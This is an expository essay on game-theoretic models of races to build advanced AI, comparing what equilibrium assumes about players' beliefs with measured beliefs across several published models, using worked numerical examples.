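# Equilibrium assumptions and measured beliefs in models of AI development races

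## What a race model assumes about beliefs

An AI race model is a mathematical description of companies or states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence first, where rushing risks disaster. Researchers use these models to work out whether competition makes everyone reckless, whether an agreement to stop could hold, and which policies would help. The models use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide.

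Most race models are solved for an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for it given what the others do. This assumes that each side correctly predicts what the others will do, and most models also assume that all sides start with the same estimate of the odds of catastrophe. To test whether the people who run laboratories, governments and investment funds think this way, researchers first need to know which beliefs an equilibrium fixes and which it leaves open.

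### Games and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and each player's ranking of the possible outcomes. Theorists usually write the ranking as numbers, called payoffs. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of two countries that can each arm or refrain. Each country gets 3 if both refrain, 2 if it alone arms, 1 if both arm, and 0 if it alone refrains. A country that expects its neighbour to refrain does best to refrain too, since 3 is more than 2. If it expects the neighbour to arm, it does best to arm, since 1 is more than 0. Each of these choices is a best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff given what the player expects the others to do.

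A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. The arming game has two equilibria: both countries refrain, or both arm. In either case, neither country gains by changing its action alone. If one arms and the other refrains, each would gain by changing its own action, so that combination is not an equilibrium.

In Osborne's account, the theory assumes that each player chooses the best action given a belief about the others, and that every such belief is correct. The second assumption is more demanding. Osborne bases it on experience, imagining players who have faced the same situation many times against changing opponents and so know how people in the opposing role behave. Players in a first race to superhuman AI would not have this experience. Osborne allows that inexperienced players may learn from other situations,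 and calls the fit of the concept to any given case "a matter of judgment".

The arming game is a version of the stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to go ahead if the other goes ahead. If the payoff for arming alone rises from 2 to 4, arming becomes each country's best action whatever the neighbour does, although both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is for both to arm. Published race models start from different games. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the race as a "trust dilemma".

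### A race between two sides

A small example, adapted from an online forum post, shows exactly when the race is one game and when it is the other. Two sides, A and B, each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, nobody builds the technology and both get 0. If someone builds it safely, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. If both race, each wins half the time. Whenever at least one side races, there is a probability p, the catastrophe probability, that the result is a catastrophe and each side gets −D. A side with D = 9 thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

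Each side's expected payoff is the average of its possible results, weighted by these probabilities. When both sides race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so the expected payoff depends only on the danger.

| What happens | Expected payoff to a side | With D = 9, p = 0.05 | With D = 9, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1 − p) − pD | +0.50 | −1.0 |
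| Both race | −pD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses alone | −(1 − p) − pD | −1.40 | −2.6 |

If A is sure that B will pause, pausing gives A a payoff of 0 and racing gives an expected payoff of (1 − p) − pD. Pausing is therefore better when p is above the critical risk, p* = 1/(1 + D). The critical risk is 0.5 for a side that thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (D = 1), 0.1 for one that thinks it is 9 times as bad (D = 9), and 0.01 for one that thinks it is 99 times as bad (D = 99).

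Now suppose A is sure that B will race. Racing gives A −pD, and pausing gives −(1 − p) − pD. The expected loss from catastrophe, pD, is the same either way, so it gives A no reason to pause, and racing is better by 1 − p however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same result in a more elaborate model and calls it the "cancellation effect".

In practice A is not sure whether B will pause or race. Let q stand for A's trust, the probability A assigns to B pausing. Racing improves A's position in the contest by 1 − p in either case, turning a standstill into a win if B pauses and a defeat into an even chance if B races. It adds danger only if B pauses, so the expected loss from that danger is q × pD. Pausing is therefore a best response when q × pD is at least 1 − p. The lowest trust that meets this condition is the critical trust, q* = (1 − p)/(pD).

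With D = 9 and p = 0.2, q* is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Using the table's payoffs, at a trust of 0.5 pausing yields −1.3 on average and racing yields −1.4, so A should pause. At a trust of 0.4, pausing yields −1.56 and racing yields −1.48, so A should race.

### When trust matters

Below the critical risk, A's trust in B does not affect A's choice. At p = 0.05 the formula gives a critical trust of 2.1, which is unreachable because a probability cannot exceed 1. The payoffs in that column are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so A would race even if B were certain to pause. Inspections that only reassured A about B would therefore not change A's choice. Only a change in the payoffs or in A's estimate of the danger could do that.

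Above the critical risk, the payoffs fall in the same order as in Osborne's arming game. There are two pure equilibria, in which each side takes one definite action: both pause, or both race. Both sides are better off if both pause than if both race, by 1.8 points at p = 0.2, but each should race if it expects the other to. Each side's action therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

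Crossing the threshold does not by itself make a pause likely. At p = 0.11, just over the line for D = 9, a side needs a trust of 0.90 in its rival before it should pause. The required trust falls as fear of the technology rises, to 0.63 at p = 0.15, 0.26 at p = 0.3 and 0.11 at p = 0.5.

In a stag hunt, reasoning alone does not guarantee that two rational sides reach the better equilibrium. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, describes rationalizable actions, which a player could choose while being rational, believing the rival is rational, believing that the rival believes the same in return, and so on. In a prisoner's dilemma, only racing is rationalizable. In a stag hunt, both actions are, because each is the best response to something a rational rival might do. Two rational sides with identical views of the danger can therefore race only because each expects the other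 to.

If a side below its critical risk pauses, contrary to the model's prediction, a mistaken view of its rival cannot be the reason, because no view of the rival would have justified the pause. Osborne makes this point about people who cooperate in laboratory experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, saying that either they do not choose the best action or the experimenter has their payoffs wrong. Above the critical risk, wrong expectations about the rival could also explain a failed prediction.

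Some of these results depend on numbers that the example holds fixed. The most consequential is p, which stays the same whether one side races or both do. Suppose instead that the danger is 0.2 with one racer and 0.3 with two. Against a racing rival, racing then yields −2.7 and pausing −2.6, so pausing is best whatever the rival does, and neither side needs to trust the other. A worse defeat makes a pause harder to reach. If the payoff from a safe loss is −3 rather than −1, the critical trust at p = 0.2 rises from 0.44 to 0.62. The critical risk stays at 0.1, because a side that expects its rival to pause has no defeat to fear, so the change does not turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

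### What equilibrium requires people to believe

The example contains three sorts of belief, which people often conflate when arguing about AI races. The first concerns the facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how near advanced AI is. The second concerns a rival's capability or aims, such as how far along its programme is, how much it wants to win, or how bad it thinks disaster would be. The third concerns a rival's conduct, which in the example means trust. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* separates a rival's "attributes" from its "strategic intentions" in much the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls doubt about what others will do "strategic uncertainty".

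Equilibrium by itself constrains only players' beliefs about what the others will do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know one another's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

Two sides can disagree sharply about the danger and still be in equilibrium. Suppose A puts the catastrophe probability at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.05, with D = 9 for both. B would race whatever A did, while A races only because B does. Each correctly expects the other to race, and neither would change course alone.

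The reverse can also happen. Suppose both sides put the danger at 0.2 and know that they agree, but A's trust is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Then A pauses and B races. The outcome is not an equilibrium, even though they agree on every fact and on each other's aims, and A gets the worst payoff in the table.

An equilibrium belief is an expectation about a rival's conduct that matches what the rival does in the model's solution. When both sides share p = 0.2 and know it, trust can take only three values in equilibrium: 1 if both pause, 0 if both race, and 0.44 in a mixed equilibrium, where each side pauses with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between pausing and racing. A measured belief is a probability or expectation obtained by surveying a decision-maker, taken from a statement or market price, or inferred from conduct. If an interviewer finds that an official puts the chance of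 a rival pausing at 0.7, that measured belief matches no equilibrium of this game.

The requirements are stricter when there are more than two competitors. If players assign probabilities to each other's actions rather than being certain of them, two laboratories may disagree about what a third will do, and it is unclear which of their beliefs the equilibrium should contain. Aumann and Brandenburger add two conditions to rule this out. The players must share a common prior, and their expectations must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

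### Uncertain rivals and the common prior

An official who answers 0.7 may be unsure what kind of rival is on the other side. That doubt is hard to model because A's choice depends on what A thinks B wants, and also on what A thinks B thinks A wants, which is a second-order belief, and so on without end. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) made this manageable by assuming that a lottery assigns each player a type, a bundle of payoffs and information. Every player knows the odds of the lottery and their own type, but not the types of the others.

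Theorists call the result a Bayesian game because players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of each player chooses a best response, given how likely each type of rival is and what that type would do.

In the same race with p = 0.2, each side can now be either cautious, with D = 9, or bold, with D = 2. A bold side has a critical risk of one third, so at p = 0.2 it races whatever it expects its rival to do. If the lottery makes each side cautious with probability 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which cautious sides pause and bold sides race. A cautious side's trust is then 0.7, above the 0.44 it needs. Everyone racing is also still an equilibrium. If the probability of caution is only 0.3, trust can't exceed 0.3, and both types race. Each side still has correct beliefs about what each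 type of rival would do, but it doesn't know which type it faces.

The shared odds of 0.7 are a common prior, which means all players start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received. Harsanyi called this "consistency" and treated it as a separate assumption, extending the theory to cases where it fails. Osborne's definition of a Bayesian game also lets players hold different priors, but few modellers use that freedom. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, describes assuming a common prior as standard in "virtually all of game theory". Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily let people differ in what they want but have been so unwilling to let them differ in their probabilities.

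Disagreement alone does not refute a common prior. Two laboratory heads who put the danger at 2% and 25% may have started with the same prior and seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of such a difference. But common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, while a questionnaire can cover only finitely many of these levels. Lipman showed that, for beliefs about beliefs up to any finite level, some model with a common prior reproduces the answers, provided the players agree on which states of the world are possible.

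A race model can have an equilibrium without a common prior. Suppose A thinks B is cautious with probability 0.7, B thinks A is cautious with probability only 0.3, and each knows the other's opinion. B will race even if it is cautious, because its trust that A will pause can be at most 0.3, below the 0.44 needed for a cautious side to pause. A knows this, so A's trust falls to zero and A races too, although it still thinks B is probably cautious. Both sides correctly predict that the other will race, so this is an equilibrium. But if A wrongly believes that B also thinks A is cautious with probability 0.7, and expects cautious sides to pause, a cautious A will pause while B races.

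## The main race models and the beliefs they build in

Most published race models assume equilibrium and a common prior. They differ mainly in how much each side knows about the others' progress and whether it can respond to rivals' actions. These choices affect the policy advice, including whether openness makes a race safer or more dangerous.

### Skill, risk-taking and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with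 probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so skill decides most races when µ is large. When µ is close to zero, risk-taking decides most races, and in equilibrium the teams take no precautions.

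Every team knows n, µ and e, agrees with the others on how dangerous each safety level is, and correctly predicts how the others will choose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this equilibrium step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. They solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds a danger of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en).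 If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a level of care s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so stronger teams take more care. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak.

With **public information**, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the danger depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e without making a challenge worthwhile. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

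Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Hiding rivals' capabilities from teams that know their own reduces the danger in some cases and increases it in others. With bitter rivals and µ = 2, publishing everyone's capability raises the danger from 0.33 to 0.42. With milder rivals and µ = 1, publishing lowers it from 0.56 to 0.42, because a team that can see it is well ahead has less reason to cut corners. When µ is large enough, secrecy is safer at any level of enmity, because the teams are unlikely to all be weak but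 two of them are still fairly likely to be close.

These comparisons vary what teams know about capability but keep their expectations about each other's conduct correct. Those expectations matter just as much. Take two teams with e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, whose equilibrium safety level is 0.5. A team that expected its rival to take no precautions would do best with a safety level of 0.33, and one that expected full precautions would do best with 0.82. The chance of disaster would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 if both teams wrongly expected no precautions, and fall to 0.18 if both wrongly expected full precautions.

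Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge shrinks the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity. Suppose e = 1, firms pledge half the prize, and they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.25 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.40. Firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. But they must also believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

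### What states know about each other's progress

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets the size of that improvement, and when it is low, a weak state can win by luck. The paper keeps the three information conditions. Both states know the distribution from which their capabilities are randomly drawn, so they have a common prior.

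Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, but the case against openness applies in fewer situations. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, and it is safer at lower values.

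Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a state taking risks because it thinks it is behind, as weak states do in their model. However, a state in the model that cannot see its rival's capability still knows the true odds of every capability the rival might have. The Air Force had the odds badly wrong, which none of the model's three information conditions allows for.

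*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead assumes that two competing states can see each other's technical knowledge. This knowledge has three levels, and luck determines how fast each state climbs them. In every period, each state sees both levels and then chooses whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Both states know how likely each version is to cause a disaster, and both consider a disaster worse than losing.

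In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing state holds off, and above about 20% there is one in which the leader holds off too. Reducing the risk from just over 17% to just under it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely.

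A close race can also be safer than one with a clear leader. The trailing state gambles on an unsafe version if enmity is high and it still has a real chance of winning, then becomes more careful if it catches up. It waits if it has little chance or does not much mind losing.

When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Their calculations show that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. In that range, each state shows restraint only if it expects the other to do so. Their figures therefore apply to states that expect restraint from each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues separately object that states are unlikely to know each other's capabilities, given how secret the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were.

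### Two countries and a shared cost

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published two models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

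Before counting the shared cost c, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average by accelerating against a baseline rival. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 makes it a stag hunt. The payoffs imply a critical trust equal to the gain divided by c, which is about 67% in this stag hunt. A country should therefore keep to the baseline only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do the same.

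Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and both countries earn interim returns until it does, so beliefs about timelines matter. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but a country earns 0.2 more in interim returns per round by keeping to the baseline than by accelerating alone. If each country must commit to one pace, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below one in six. Longer timelines make restraint easier here because the interim returns count for more, but they would make it harder if accelerating brought higher interim returns.

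The RAND report often refers to "perceived" benefits and risks, but its model gives both countries the same information and perceptions. The report leaves private information and differing perceptions to future work. It concludes that if the United States and China both came to believe that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, their incentives could favour cooperation. Until they agree, the country that sees less danger can still make both accelerate.

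The second RAND model, by Root, opens with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. More trust would not change that. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might enable, followed by repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can have the opposite effect in Abraham and colleagues' model. In Root's model, conditions for cooperation appear only when existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time are added.

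### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger can make restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a different conclusion through the cancellation effect. In its model, two states are already racing, and each decides when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. The first state to deploy wins a prize V if its system is safe, and the second gets little or nothing. A catastrophe does damage D to each state, and its probability p falls as the states spend longer on safety research.

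If the second state gets nothing, deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD − I on average, and coming second is worth −pD. Both include the expected loss pD, so a state deploys if the prize V exceeds I/(1 − p), however large D is. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p). The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

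With p = 0.2, I = 10 and D = 100, a state deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment is not worthwhile in itself until the prize exceeds 37.5. Doubling D to 200 raises the second threshold to 62.5 but leaves the first at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without delaying deployment.

This result depends on what a state believes its rival will do. The paper contrasts its model with Abraham and colleagues', in which countries choose before the race begins. In the paper's model, the rival accelerates by default, so a state that waits expects its rival to deploy and create the same danger. This in effect sets trust, the probability q that a state assigns to its rival also waiting, to zero. If trust can be higher and waiting together is worth 0, a state deploys once the prize exceeds (I + q × pD)/(1 − p). With the original numbers, this threshold is 12.5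 when trust is zero, 25 when it is 0.5 and 37.5 when it is 1. At a trust of 0.5, doubling D raises the threshold from 25 to 37.5, so a larger catastrophe is again a stronger deterrent.

The paper allows for something similar when it discusses inspections. A leader that is confident its rival cannot deploy for a long time can ignore the race and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But inspections could also show a lagging state that its rival is about to succeed, which could lead the lagging state to deploy an unsafe system first.

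One version of the model drops the assumption that both sides see the same danger. Each state believes its own precautions are better than its rival's, which the paper calls the "Saviour's Trap". Each state therefore sees deploying first as a way to protect the world from its rival's carelessness, and this benefit grows with D. Suppose a state puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.20 if it deploys and 0.25 if its rival does. With D = 100, it deploys once the prize passes 6.25 rather than 12.5. With D = 200, it deploys for any prize at all. The states that fear catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to hurry. At least one state must be wrong about being the safer one, but both act on the belief.

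Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to deploy, as it does in Bova and colleagues' model. With the original numbers, if the second state received 40% of the prize, neither state would deploy until deployment benefited the two combined.

### Firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which rivals have time to react. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh start from this call and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

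In this model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed pace, g, which is slower than that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate, β. Both firms know the hazard and can always see each other's capability and the safety threshold.

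Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance together with it, and a leader may slow down until its rival catches up. Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

- **Only racing**, if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Two firms that race together gain more in faster profit growth than they lose to the danger.
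- **Racing or pacing**, if the hazard is between that value and (1 − g)α. Both firms do better by pacing together, but each should race if it expects the other always to race.
- **Only pacing**, if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. A leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the firm behind creates no danger until it catches up.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing values are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example at a hazard of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. Two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit from pacing together and about 0.34 from racing. If one firm starts slightly ahead of a rival that always races, it races at once, because that gives it 0.3448, slightly more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up.

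In the low range, both firms do better when both race than when both pace, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. The middle range resembles a stag hunt, and it is the only range where the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not begin pacing from every starting point. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up is not worthwhile, and the firms race.

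In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours pacing because a leading firm that slows down removes the danger for a time, and its rival can slow down in response. But a larger catastrophe does not delay deployment in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a state that waits still faces the same danger from its rival.

The three ranges also depend on both firms having the same estimate of the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider firms that disagree about it. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.3 would race even if its rival was pacing, while a firm that estimated it at 0.9 would be willing to pace if its rival did.

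In another version of the model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because companies develop AI systems internally before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. Whatever the delay, pacing fails at low hazards and survives at high ones. At hazards in between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum delay under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about 0.61 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. The units do not correspond to months or years, but the comparison shows that pacing can survive less secrecy when firms have less fear of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

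Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information can be dangerous, because information has different uses in the two models. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so they can use information about capability only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use information to detect that a rival has stopped pacing, and race in response. The prospect of that response keeps both firms pacing when the hazard is moderate.

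### Which models let beliefs differ

Private information lets players hold different estimates of a rival's capability, but in these models they start from a common prior. *The Saviour's Trap* goes further by letting two sides disagree about the danger itself. In all the equilibrium models, players still correctly predict how their rivals will behave given what those rivals know. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines what happens when firms doubt an opponent's rationality.

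*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who form no expectations. It simulates a population in which developers tend to copy strategies that have earned more. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Ignoring the rules speeds up development but risks a disaster for the developer that ignores them.

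In a short race where ignoring the rules makes development 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better by being safe if the probability of disaster is above 0.33. If they imitate each other, they end up safe only when that probability is above 0.78. Between those values, they end up unsafe even though they would all be better off safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. They find that below 0.33, regulation could make people worse off by slowing useful innovation. Competition can therefore reduce safety even when developers don't try to predict each other's behaviour.

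| Model | Beliefs about the danger | Knowledge of a rival's capability | Expectation of a rival's conduct | Are differing beliefs allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Same for all | None, own only, or everyone's | Correct | Only about capability, from a common prior |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Same for both | None, own only, or both | Correct | Only about capability, from a common prior |
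| Stafford and colleagues | Same for both | Seen every period | Correct, in the lowest-risk equilibrium | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Same for both | Countries are identical | Correct | No, left for future work |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Same for both, except in the Saviour's Trap | States are identical, except in safety in the Saviour's Trap | The rival deploys if this side waits | Yes, about whose AI is safer |
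| Fudenberg and Koh | Same for both | Seen at once or after a delay | Correct | No, though a delay can hide progress |
| Han and colleagues | None needed | None needed | None, since players imitate | Does not apply |

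## The case for keeping equilibrium beliefs

A modeller could ask officials and executives what they expect their rivals to do, and use the answers in place of the assumption that players predict each other correctly. Defenders of equilibrium mostly accept that people can be wrong about their rivals, but they argue that people revise wrong beliefs, which makes those beliefs a poor basis for a theory and a worse one for policy advice.

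### Forecasts that survive publication

In the two-sided race with D = 9 and p = 0.2, a side should pause if its trust is at least 0.44. Suppose a survey finds that A's trust is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. A modeller who uses these numbers will forecast that A pauses and B races. But if A believes the forecast, A will race too, since pausing alone yields −2.6 and racing yields −1.8, and the forecast will be wrong. Forecasts that both sides will race or that both will pause do not have this problem, because a side that believes either one has reason to act as forecast.

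Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, traces to John Nash the idea that players who know the structure of a game can use its solution to predict what everyone will do. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that players should instead assign their own probabilities to what opponents will do. Harsanyi defended equilibrium in his 1982 reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, arguing that their approach discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Aumann (1987) made the same complaint in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, saying that a rational player must consider how the others reason about him.

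In the simplest race, knowing that its rival is rational helps a side little. Below the critical risk, a side should race regardless of what it knows about its rival. Above the critical risk, a rational rival might either pause or race, so knowing that it is rational doesn't rule out either choice.

The information is more useful when a side is unsure what kind of rival it faces. In the earlier example, A thinks B is probably cautious but knows that B doubts A's caution. A would pause if it relied only on its own estimate of 0.7, but it races once it considers how B reasons.

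Aumann concedes that the usual argument for equilibrium can look circular, because each player does their part only if they expect the other to do the same. Many people, Aumann writes, will find this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". The argument from consistency also applies only to some wrong beliefs. If A's trust is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, neither holds an equilibrium belief, but both sides pause, which is an equilibrium outcome. Publishing a forecast that both will pause would only make them more confident.

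### What two laboratories would need to know

To avoid circular reasoning, each side needs a reason to expect a particular action from the other. The simplest such reason would be knowing what the rival will do. Aumann and Brandenburger also proved that when two players are unsure of each other's actions, the probabilities they assign to those actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know each other's payoffs, know that both are rational, and know those probabilities. Here, to "know" something means to assign it a probability of 1.

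The race with D = 9 and p = 0.2 shows how the proof works. If A's trust is 0.6, A is unsure whether B will pause or race. But A knows B's payoffs, B's trust, and that B is rational, so A can work out what B will do unless B is exactly indifferent, which requires B's trust to be 0.44. By the same reasoning, B can be unsure about A only if A's trust is also 0.44, which contradicts the 0.6. Only trusts of 1, 0 and 0.44 are consistent with this reasoning. Two sides with trusts of 0.6 and 0.3 must therefore lack some of this knowledge about each other.

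Two rival laboratories would struggle to meet these conditions, starting with the one on payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger allow a player's payoff to be whatever that player expects to get, which in a race depends on the player's estimate of the danger. So each laboratory must be certain how likely the other thinks a catastrophe is. A chief executive's public statements are some evidence, but a rival cannot be sure they are sincere.

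Each laboratory must also be certain that the other will choose the best action for a single set of payoffs, although a company's directors, investors and staff may want different things. Aumann and Brandenburger say that examples can show the theorem failing when both players are rational but don't know this about each other.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing the rival's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether one can know what others think, and give the example of someone buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and the buyer has seen them too, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example. AI laboratories have no such statistics, because nobody has yet run a race to superhuman AI.

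Knowing the rival's choice directly is less demanding, because a laboratory then doesn't need to know the rival's payoffs or beliefs. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped training would come close to providing that knowledge. The conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model would too, because each firm always sees the other's progress, though past progress doesn't guarantee what a firm will do next. The equilibrium assumption is therefore easiest to defend where monitoring already works.

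A third competitor makes the conditions harder to meet, as Aumann and Brandenburger show with a small game. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player is equally likely to choose heads or tails. A third player can take a sure 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the first two match and nothing otherwise. If the first two choose independently, the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. But if the third player believes the other two will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 and the third player takes it. All three are rational, know each other's beliefs, and agree on the odds of heads for each player, but they are not in equilibrium because they have no common prior.

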